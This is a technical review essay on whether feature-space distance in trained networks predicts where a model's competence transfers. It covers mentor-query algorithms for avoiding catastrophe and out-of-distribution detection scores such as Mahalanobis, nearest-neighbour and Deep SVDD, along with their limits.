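# Does distance in a model's own representations predict where its competence transfers?

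## Asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar

Feature-space distance measures how differently a trained neural network encodes two inputs. Researchers use it to estimate whether a model that does well on the cases it learned from will also do well on a new one. A cautious system acts when the new case is close to those it learned from, and stops, raises a flag or hands the decision to someone else when the case is far from them. This caution matters most for AI agents, programs that take a series of actions in the world, because some of their mistakes are permanent.

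Driverless taxis already depend on asking people for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. The assistants answer requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice, but they do not watch the cars continuously. The arrangement works only while requests are rare. During a San Francisco power outage in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. The software treats dark signals as four-way stops, but it also sent a burst of requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Coding agents also ask for help. Anthropic found that on complex tasks its Claude Code stopped to ask users questions more often than users interrupted it,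 according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

An agent that asks for help too seldom can cause lasting harm. Most learning algorithms learn by trial and error, which would be dangerous in a surgical robot. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting harm, an agent with no other information can only guess between them. A mentor, a more capable supervisor who can show the right action, removes the need to guess. The agent still needs a rule for when to ask, and it has to apply that rule before it knows how its own choice would turn out. It can base the rule on how similar the present situation is to those in which it already knows what to do.

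### Some terms

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called the input's representation, or feature vector. If these numbers are used as coordinates, each input is a point in a feature space, and one can compute the distance between any two inputs. A layer that outputs 500 numbers gives a 500-dimensional space.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, so an X-ray from an unfamiliar make of scanner can be OOD even if the model reads it perfectly. Competence transfers when correct or safe behaviour carries over to new situations. Deferral means handing a decision to the mentor.

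Researchers often grade a distance score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model fails on two inputs, at distances 0.9 and 0.4 from its training data, and succeeds on three, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If failures are the positive cases, the failure is farther away in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. A distance score may separate one hospital's scans from another's with an AUROC near 1 and still do no better than chance at finding the scans that the model misreads.

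### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model the agent's problem mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input x, a list of numbers that encodes its situation, and either acts or queries the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff μ(x, y) of an action y is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, even a single car crash or a serious medical error.

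The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, because that product is its chance of getting through all T rounds. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rounds. Standard learning theory adds payoffs and requires only that the average shortfall per round shrink, which allows any number of serious errors as long as they become rarer. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total shortfall to approach zero as T grows. They define this shortfall, or "regret", as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so a careless mentor makes for a careless agent.

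The problem is also hard because the agent never observes its payoffs, since in life one sees whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. In addition, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must fall towards zero.

The agent must therefore infer something about inputs on which it has had no advice. One established approach, the Bayesian one, is to keep and update a probability for every way the world might be, but this quickly becomes too much to compute. Another, known as learning to defer, compares estimated success rates for the model and the human expert, so it needs some record of how each performs. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, define novelty without using distance. They call a moment novel to the extent that a short program reading the agent's history could halt at exactly that moment. Their agent yields to a mentor whenever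 its predicted reward drops too low, and they prove guarantees of both safety and performance. But their agent is a mathematical ideal based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly.

Distance is much cheaper. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here x is the present input and x′ an earlier one. The mentor's policy is π, so π(x) is what the mentor would do now and π(x′) is what the mentor did then. The left side is the difference in safety between these two actions if taken in the present situation. On the right, ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and L is a fixed positive number that sets how fast the difference in safety can grow with that distance.

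If L = 2 and the distance is 0.03, copying the mentor's action from x′ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. So if the mentor's own action has a 0.99 chance of avoiding catastrophe, the copied action has at least a 0.93 chance. At a distance of 0.5, the maximum reduction reaches 1, and the formula no longer gives any guarantee.

Local generalization follows from a more familiar assumption, Lipschitz continuity, when the mentor always picks the best action. Lipschitz continuity means that the payoff of any fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance. If π(x), the best action at x, is used at x′ instead, its payoff falls by at most L times the distance between them. The borrowed action, π(x′), is the best action at x′, so its payoff there is at least as high as that of π(x). If π(x′) is then used at x, its payoff falls by at most the same amount again.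 At x, π(x′) is therefore worse than π(x) by at most 2L times the distance, so local generalization holds with 2L in place of L.

### What the theorems give

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a distance check. The learner, a version of the standard Hedge method, keeps a weight on each candidate policy and occasionally queries the mentor at random to see which candidates agree with the mentor. It uses the weights to propose an action. The algorithm then finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that action. If the distance from the current input to that stored input exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

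Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the harm of each departure. The expected loss of safety over all rounds is therefore at most L × threshold × the expected number of departures. With L = 2, a threshold of 0.03 and ten expected departures, this bound is 0.6, which is far too much for an agent in a dangerous job. The threshold must therefore shrink as the number of rounds grows, but a smaller threshold makes the agent ask for help more often. Plaut and colleagues show how to set the threshold so that regret and the query rate both go to zero.

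Their proof needs the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Roughly, the policies in the class cannot produce arbitrary patterns of action over arbitrarily many inputs. (The formal conditions are a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that do not bunch up too tightly.)

Without a learnable class, local generalization is not enough. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections and let the correct action in each be independent of the others. Because the sections are narrow, each wrong action carries only a small chance of catastrophe, but the errors add up. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and at most 1,000 queries, the agent never asks for help in at least nine in ten sections. In those sections it is wrong about half the time, and each error carries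 an average 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. Over about 450,000 such errors, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor avoids it with certainty.

A learnable class is also not enough without local generalization. Suppose the mentor takes one action inside a single hidden stretch of the interval and the other action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor is fatal. The class is simple and the inputs arrive uniformly at random, but an agent whose queries become rare will probably never ask about the hidden stretch, where one wrong guess is fatal.

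In this first model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs, so an agent that has driven into a ditch can still match the mentor by doing what the mentor would do once there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They let actions determine which states come next, with no resets and no guarantee that the agent can undo its actions, and they compared the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state lead to nearly the same probabilities over next states. Under that assumption and a learnable policy class, average regret per round and the query rate again go to zero, even with infinitely many possible states.

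The bound on queries grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions. For a million rounds, leaving out constant factors, the bound is about 32,000 queries in one dimension, 534,000 in ten, and 986,000 in 500, or nearly one per round. The exponent reflects how many points it takes to cover an n-dimensional space when the agent starts with no data. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set could improve the bounds considerably, and most deployed models start with one. For a network with hundreds of features, though, the theorem explains why asking can work in principle but gives little indication of how many questions a real agent would need.

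### What the algorithm must know about the encoding

The inputs x can be any encoding of the agent's situation, also called an embedding, and not only raw camera pixels or positions on a map. Plaut and colleagues require only that some embedding satisfying local generalization exist. The algorithm doesn't use the coordinates or the value of L, but it requires the exact distance in the embedding from the present input to the nearest relevant stored one. In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect OOD detector, which they call a major open problem.

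The assumption that some encoding satisfies local generalization is weak on its own. Any encoding can be made to satisfy it by adding a coordinate that records the mentor's action, scaled so that situations calling for different actions lie at least 1/L apart. Where the actions agree, borrowing one causes no loss, and where they differ, the permitted loss is already at least 1. But nobody can compute distances in that space without knowing what the mentor would do, which is what the agent was going to ask.

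The follow-up gives a medical example of the same difficulty. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risk. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, an encoding that represents size as a single plain coordinate would place two very different cases close together. A better encoding would separate them, but someone would have to know about the jump to build it.

A trained network already provides an encoding, so its feature vectors are the obvious candidate for a practical distance check. The theorems do not establish whether these vectors qualify. Training adjusts features so that the network's outputs fit the training data, but nothing in that process requires the distance between two feature vectors to limit the harm of treating one situation like the other. In the extreme case, two situations that call for different actions receive the same feature vector. The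 distance is then zero, so the formula allows no loss, and if the wrong action is any less safe, the formula fails for every value of L. Experiments would have to determine whether the features of actual networks come close enough to a suitable embedding.

### Two ways for similarity to fail

A situation can look new to a model that would handle it well. If a mentor is available, the model asks an unnecessary question, which is tolerable until many such questions arrive at once. Without a mentor, it leaves undone work that it could have done well. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent that can either run an existing policy or do nothing, where running the policy gains at most 1 per round but can lose any amount. They measured novelty by distance from a point where the policy is known to work. If every input is very far from that point, the agent cannot tell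 whether the policy works everywhere or gets steadily worse with distance. Because a single trial could be ruinous if the policy does get worse, a cautious agent never runs it, even when it would work everywhere.

The opposite failure occurs when a situation looks familiar but the model handles it badly. An input is out-of-model-scope for a model if the model gets it wrong, whether or not the input is novel. When such an input is close to the stored examples, it passes the distance check, and the agent acts without asking the mentor for help.

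## How distance in feature space is measured

Feature-space distance scores use different formulas, but most follow the same steps. An engineer chooses a layer of the trained network, usually the penultimate one, whose feature vectors feed the final output. Running the training data through the network gives one vector per training input. The engineer either stores these vectors or summarizes them, such as by averaging each class. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the stored vectors a feature bank. When a new input arrives, the network computes its vector, and a formula gives a single number for that vector's distance from the stored vectors or summary. If the number exceeds a threshold, the system treats the input as novel. Most of these methods leave the network unchanged, so they work with any model whose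 internal features are available.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold normally comes from familiar data alone, because nobody has a sample of everything that might turn up later. The engineer scores the training inputs, sorts the scores and picks a percentile. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the rule for a chosen error rate α: with n distances in ascending order, the threshold is the one at position n(1 − α). For 50,000 training images and α = 0.05, that is the 47,500th distance. (A stored vector is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so a nearest-neighbour score has to leave each vector out of its own comparison or use familiar inputs kept out of the store.)

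With that threshold, about 5 percent of familiar inputs set off a false alarm, so an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day in a world just like its training would still ask for help about 50 times a day. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used percentiles in this way to control how often a game-playing agent asked for help. When they set the threshold on the agent's confidence in its actions at the pth percentile of the training scores, the agent asked for help on very nearly p percent of steps.

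A percentile threshold fixes the rate of false alarms but not the share of novel inputs that pass as familiar. To measure that share, researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar test inputs pass, then calculate what percentage of novel inputs also pass. They call this percentage the false-positive rate because they treat "familiar" as the positive answer. A lower rate is better, and "miss rate" is a plainer name for it.

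The miss rates and AUROCs below all measure how well a method detects novel inputs, not how well it predicts the network's errors. In a typical test, the familiar images come from the dataset the network was trained on, and the novel images come from a different one. Whether the network classifies an image correctly does not affect the score.

### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance weights every direction in feature space equally. But a network's features vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a deviation that is common in one direction may be rare in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing each deviation by the features' usual spread in that direction.

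Suppose a cluster of training vectors has mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix diag(4, 0.25). The two axes are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25 and therefore standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean and a Mahalanobis distance of 3/2 = 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) has a Euclidean distance of 1.5 and a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the two measures rank the points in opposite order. If an agent asks for help when the distance exceeds 2, an agent using Euclidean distance would ask at the first point and act alone at the second, while one using Mahalanobis distance would do the opposite.

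Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to the features of image classifiers. They averaged the training vectors of each class c to get a class mean μ_c. They then took every training vector's deviation from its own class mean and computed one covariance matrix Σ from all of these deviations together. The squared distance from a new vector z to class c is

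d_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, does the dividing. For the point (0, 1.5) above, this gives 1.5²/0.25 = 9, the square of 3. The novelty score is the squared distance to the closest class. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means a more familiar input.)

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for sharing one covariance matrix across classes. If each class forms a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, and all the clouds have the same shape, then the class probabilities take exactly the form that a standard classifier's output layer computes. They concluded that a trained classifier's features might form such clouds. The match is suggestive, but other arrangements of the features can produce the same outputs.

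The score still separated familiar inputs from novel ones well. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and used photographs of house numbers as novel inputs. The score's AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the probability the classifier assigned to its top answer. Two additions raised the score's AUROC to 0.991. One shifts each input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which tends to reduce the distance more for familiar inputs than for novel ones. The other takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with the weights learned from validation examples.

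Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called the shared covariance implausible and looked for another explanation of the results. They ranked the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network's feature space by how much the training data varied along each. A simple classifier that used only the top nine directions reached 94.1 percent accuracy, as high as with all 512. One that used the other 503 reached 20.5 percent, where guessing would give 10. But a single Gaussian fitted to those 503 directions, with no information about classes, detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the full score. The distance was therefore detecting differences that the classifier hardly used and that need not affect its answers.

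### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance is worse at detecting novel inputs when they resemble familiar ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to features that familiar and novel inputs share. The squared distance is a sum with one term for each direction in feature space. In a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 lay farther out than familiar images in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The two sets had similar distances in the remaining directions, but those terms made up much of the total and obscured the difference.

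If the features are roughly Gaussian, each direction adds 1 on average to a familiar input's squared distance. Over 500 shared directions, the sum averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32. If a novel input's differences in the directions that matter add 9 to its squared distance, random variation in the other directions will usually hide them.

Ren and colleagues fit one more Gaussian, this time to all the training vectors regardless of class, and subtract the squared distance to it:

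relative distance = d_c² − d_0²

Here d_0² is the squared distance to the overall Gaussian, and the score is again the smallest value over the classes. In directions unrelated to class, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their terms nearly cancel.

In a simple example, two equally common classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. Over all the data, the mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 10 and 1, because the gap between the classes adds 9 to the first. A novel input at (0, 0), midway between the classes, has a squared distance of 9 to either class and 0 to the overall Gaussian, so its relative distance is 9 − 0 = 9. A familiar input at (3, 3.5) is typical of the second class except in the second feature, which carries no information about class. Its squared distance is 12.25 to that class and 9/10 + 12.25 = 13.15 to the overall Gaussian,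 so its relative distance is 12.25 − 13.15 = −0.9. Relative distance correctly ranks the novel input as more novel, whereas distance to the nearest class alone ranks the familiar input as more novel.

The correction raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.531, barely better than guessing, to 0.690 on a benchmark of DNA sequences. It helped much less on most models that were first trained on large general data sets and then trained further on the task. One such image model scored 0.944 with the plain distance and 0.931 with the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that the further training removes most of the shared features that cause the problem.

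The subtraction also cancels terms for features unrelated to class, so the relative score can miss an input that is unusual only in those features. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that such features were enough to detect the house numbers. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns very different images and the other similar ones, but an engineer choosing a score in advance seldom knows which kind of novelty to expect.

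The DNA experiment also showed that a distance score can get worse as the model improves. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2 to 85.7 percent, while the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis score fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative score improved along with accuracy.

### Scaling vectors to unit length

Plain Mahalanobis distance also gives very different results on networks of similar quality. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The miss rate on a set of novel images was 58.2 percent for the more accurate classifier (87.1 percent accuracy) and 31.3 percent for the other (84.5 percent accuracy).

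Müller and Hein trace the gap to the assumption that the vectors in every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. In about 1,000 dimensions, this implies that vectors within a class have nearly equal lengths. In the more accurate network, lengths varied strongly both within and between classes. A single covariance matrix then fits some classes too loosely, and the score tends to correlate with vector length. Short vectors received small distances whether or not the input was familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so they could pass as ordinary photographs.

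The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every vector then has length 1, so only its direction affects the distances. On the more accurate network, the miss rate fell from 58.2 to 31.3 percent, level with the other network's.

Across 44 ImageNet models and five sets of novel images, scaling the vectors lowered the average miss rate from 42.5 to 34.9 percent, so about one novel image in three still passed as familiar. Three models did not improve. Two of them came from a training recipe that already produced vectors of consistent length, so scaling changed little. Müller and Hein also tried 17 kinds of artificial images that should be easy to detect. On three networks, the plain distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of them, and the scaled version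 failed on none.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score needs no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the training vectors, scale them to unit length and measure the Euclidean distance from a new vector z to the k-th closest stored one:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The scaling reduced the miss rate on an ImageNet model by 61 percentage points, because familiar images had longer vectors than novel ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

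The choice of k balances two kinds of mistake. If the three closest stored vectors lie at distances 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 0.1 with k = 1 and 0.9 with k = 3. The larger k works better when the vector at 0.1 is a stray, such as a mislabelled or damaged training image. But if a rare type of input has only 20 stored examples, far from everything else, k = 50 makes every new case of that type look novel. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best k is smaller when fewer vectors are stored. When they kept a random 1 percent of the ImageNet vectors, the best k dropped from 1,000 to 10, and the miss rate rose only from 38.5 to 39.2 percent.

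A score with a large k estimates how dense the training data are around an input. Unlike the distance check of Plaut and colleagues, it doesn't account for which actions were right for the neighbours, so an input still gets a low score if it lies in a dense region where the right answer changes abruptly.

On a standard ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues found a miss rate of 54.7 percent for nearest neighbours and 87.4 percent for Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein tested more models on other sets of novel images and found that plain Mahalanobis distance did better on average, with a miss rate of 42.5 percent compared with 48.9 percent for nearest neighbours. Which method does better depends heavily on how the network was trained.

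The stored training vectors can cause errors. Liu and colleagues found that some of them lie far from the rest, and that in some features these extreme vectors are closer to novel inputs than to familiar ones. Their method clips each extreme value to a percentile limit before computing distances. With nearest neighbours on ImageNet, this cut the miss rate by 5.65 points for the novel images that most resembled the training data.

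### The effect of many dimensions

As the number of dimensions grows, distance becomes less useful for telling near points from far ones. When points are scattered at random, the closest and the farthest end up at almost the same distance. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates this with 50,000 random points in a cube with sides of length 1. To capture ten of them, a smaller cube must take up 10/50,000, or 0.0002, of the volume. In two dimensions, its side is the square root of 0.0002, or about 0.014. In 2,048 dimensions, the size of many image networks' penultimate layer, its side is the 2,048th root, or 0.9958, so the ten nearest neighbours may come from almost anywhere in the space.

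Ghosal and colleagues also bound the error in using nearest-neighbour distances to estimate how much denser the data are in familiar regions than in novel ones. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

(k/N)^(1/m) + 1/√k

where N is the number of stored vectors and m the number of dimensions. Raising k increases the first term and reduces the second. With k = 50 and N = 50,000, the first term is about 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.987 in 512. Doubling the store in 512 dimensions lowers it only to 0.985, so collecting more data hardly helps. The query bound of Plaut and colleagues deteriorates for a related reason.

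Real features, however, do not fill their space evenly. Kamoi and Kobayashi's network needed only nine of its 512 directions to classify images, and this structure helps explain why nearest neighbours work at all. Ghosal and colleagues exploit it by training the network so that each class depends on a small subset of features. This cut the average miss rate of the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-100 from 47.2 to 31.3 percent. An intermediate subset size works best, because too small a subset loses the information that separates familiar from novel inputs. The method also changes how the network is trained from the start, so it cannot be used on a model that has already been trained.

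### Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a network specifically to produce a useful distance. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, fix a centre c and train a network φ on normal examples to minimize the average of

‖φ(x) − c‖²

plus a small penalty on large weights. Training pulls the normal data into a tight ball around c, and the network has to learn what the normal examples have in common to achieve this. The score for a new input is its squared distance from the centre. If c = (1, 1) and the network maps an input to (1.2, 0.9), the score is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. A second version of the method also learns the ball's radius and lets a chosen fraction of the training data fall outside. Neither version needs to store the training data.

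A network can minimise this objective perfectly by mapping every input to c, but then every distance is zero and nothing looks novel. To guard against this collapse, Ruff and colleagues set c to the network's average output before training and keep it fixed. They also remove the constant terms that networks usually add at each layer, and avoid activation functions that could reproduce their effect. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as a weakness, and adds that the centre and radius are rough estimates rather than optimal values.

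Another weakness is that the ball can contain large empty regions, as *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out. Training draws the data towards the centre but does not spread them evenly around it. A novel input that lands in an empty region gets the same score as a normal input at the same distance from the centre.

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by treating one class as normal and the other nine as novel. On handwritten digits, the AUROC of the simpler version ranged from 0.885 to 0.997, depending on which digit was normal. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.508 for birds, close to chance, to 0.759 for ships. Trinh and colleagues later applied Deep SVDD both to raw game images and to a trained agent's penultimate features. When applied to the features, it can detect only novelty that affects them.

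### Choosing a layer

All of these scores depend on the layer that supplies the vectors. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection*, measured this dependence on chest X-rays. They computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in two common network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16. In one test, they trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on scans that showed no medical devices, then used scans with pacemakers as the novel inputs. In another, they trained only on men's scans and tested on women's.

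| Novel scans | Network | AUROC at last hidden layer | AUROC at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet18 | 0.571 | 0.751 |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.558 | 0.764 |
| Women | ResNet18 | 0.556 | 0.722 |
| Women | VGG16 | 0.552 | 0.763 |

At the last hidden layer, the usual choice, the score was only slightly better than guessing. An engineer who tested only that layer might conclude that the pacemaker had not affected the network's features, even though features a few steps earlier gave a usable signal. The figures for the best layer are an upper limit, though, because Anthony and Kamnitsas needed the novel scans to identify that layer.

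The best layer also changed with the kind of novelty. In ResNet18, the best layer was after operation 51 for pacemakers and after operation 44 for women's scans. When Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted artificial marks onto X-rays, grey squares and white rings were easiest to detect at different depths, and layer weights tuned for one mark worsened detection of the other. This is a problem for the weighted sum of Lee and colleagues, which can only suit the kinds of novelty included when the weights were set.

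Anthony and Kamnitsas propose placing several detectors at different depths and flagging a scan if any one of them does. With four detectors on ResNet18, the balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on familiar and novel scans, was 71.4 percent for pacemakers and women's scans together. A single weighted sum reached 68.1 percent. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the four thresholds using both kinds of novel scan, so the 71.4 percent is also a best case. More detectors also mean more false alarms. If each of four independent detectors flags 5 percent of familiar inputs, together they flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. To bring the total back to 5 percent, each would have to flag only about 1.3 percent, and they would then miss more novel scans.

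## What a trained model's features leave out

A distance score can use only the information in the feature vectors. Training a classifier tends to leave some information about the input out of those vectors, because the training objective depends only on how well the network separates its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that learns to tell cars from trucks. Its training doesn't require a feature that separates dogs from vehicles, so if a dog shares whatever the network uses to recognise trucks, its vector may lie among the vectors for trucks.

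### Why training removes information

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism in a linear model. Each input is x = y·a + s, where the label y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that carries the label, and s is the rest of the input, which is unrelated to the label. The network computes features z = Ax and predicts y from them. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a adds to the penalty without improving the prediction, so training removes it.

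If a = (1, 0), for example, the trained network ignores the second coordinate, so it gives the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) the same features. The distance between their features is zero, even if the second coordinate stayed between −1 and 1 during training.

Deep networks are not linear, but weight penalties act on them too, and engineers often vary the colour and cropping of training images at random so that the network learns to ignore both. These methods usually remove only part of the information that the task doesn't need. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, the 503 directions that hardly helped classification still separated house numbers from familiar photographs. Researchers call it feature collapse when novel inputs end up in the same region of feature space as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) credits the term to Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues.

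Losing some information also lets competence transfer. A network that gives a cat nearly the same features in sunlight and in shade can recognise it in both. The loss is harmful when the missing information would change what the agent should do.

### Collisions and local generalization

Suppose two situations x and x′ have the same feature vector, h(x) = h(x′), but the mentor would brake at x and drive on at x′. If braking at x avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99 and driving on does so with probability 0.49, then copying the action from x′ lowers that probability by 0.5. Under the local generalization formula of Plaut and colleagues, the drop can be at most L times the distance between the feature vectors. That distance is 0, so no finite L satisfies the formula.

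Near-collisions are almost as bad. If the two vectors lie 0.01 apart, L must be at least 0.5/0.01 = 50. With L = 50, the permitted loss reaches 1 at a distance of 0.02, so the assumption guarantees nothing beyond that distance.

If h(x) and h(x′) are identical, a smaller threshold does not help. Once the mentor has driven on at x′, the agent has a stored example of that action at distance zero from x, so x passes the check at any threshold. More advice does not help either, because no policy that reads only h(x) can match a mentor who acts differently in the two situations. If the network also computes its output from these features, the output is the same for both situations, and so is any confidence score based on it. The agent has to get the missing information from an earlier layer, a different kind of training or another model.

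Different inputs can have matching features by accident, as when a game-playing agent's features do not represent the coin it is supposed to reach. Someone can also create a match deliberately by altering an input so that its features match those of a familiar one.

### Measuring the overlap

Exact collisions are an extreme case. Li and colleagues measured how much novel and familiar inputs overlap in practice by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of a novel set. They then tested it on held-out images from both sets. The oracle is trained on examples of the novel inputs, which an ordinary detector doesn't have, so they treat its AUROC as a stand-in for the best result any feature-based method could reach. They call the gap between that AUROC and 1 irreducible error.

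They applied this test to the penultimate-layer features of two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), all trained on ImageNet. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, and from the Textures and iNaturalist collections. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate novel from familiar images.

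Calling this error "irreducible" slightly overstates it. A classifier with a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one cannot, and Anthony and Kamnitsas found useful signals in earlier layers when the penultimate layer had almost none. But most engineers compute distances from the penultimate layer, so they will probably miss novel inputs that the oracle cannot separate.

In a smaller experiment that shows the problem more plainly, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95 percent accuracy. When they used dogs as the novel class, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The network needed features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs have those too. This confusion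 wouldn't matter for an agent that brakes for any animal, but it could cause serious harm if the agent dispenses veterinary drugs.

A low AUROC can also come from a faulty benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap between oracles and ordinary detectors on other benchmarks, but it also describes a benchmark whose "novel" images included a class from the training data. The AUROC was 0.326, meaning the detector usually ranked the "novel" images as more familiar than the familiar ones. Without that class, the AUROC was 0.911.

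### Choosing the useful directions

Ren and colleagues found that irrelevant directions can obscure the difference between familiar and novel inputs in the distance score, even when the features contain that difference. Li and colleagues also measured this effect. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on the features of familiar and novel inputs together. They then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC.

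This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle, so the features contained most of the information that the score missed.

However, Li and colleagues needed the novel images to find these directions. The best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. Tuning the distance to one kind of novelty may therefore make it worse at detecting others. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant directions using only familiar data, either improved the vision transformers' detection negligibly or made it worse.

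Modelling the familiar data more accurately does not solve this either. Li and colleagues started with the measured covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features and moved it step by step towards the identity matrix, at which point Mahalanobis distance becomes Euclidean distance. The fit to familiar data got worse at every step, while detection of ImageNet-OOD images got better. A distance based on a good description of the training data can still be a poor one, because the description does not show which departures from those data matter.

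### A theorem on distance failure

Many practical systems train on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides from one type of microscope or pictures from one satellite. Images in every class come from the same equipment and look broadly similar, so neither property helps to tell the classes apart. Yang and colleagues argue that training therefore suppresses the features that would show that an image came from a different source.

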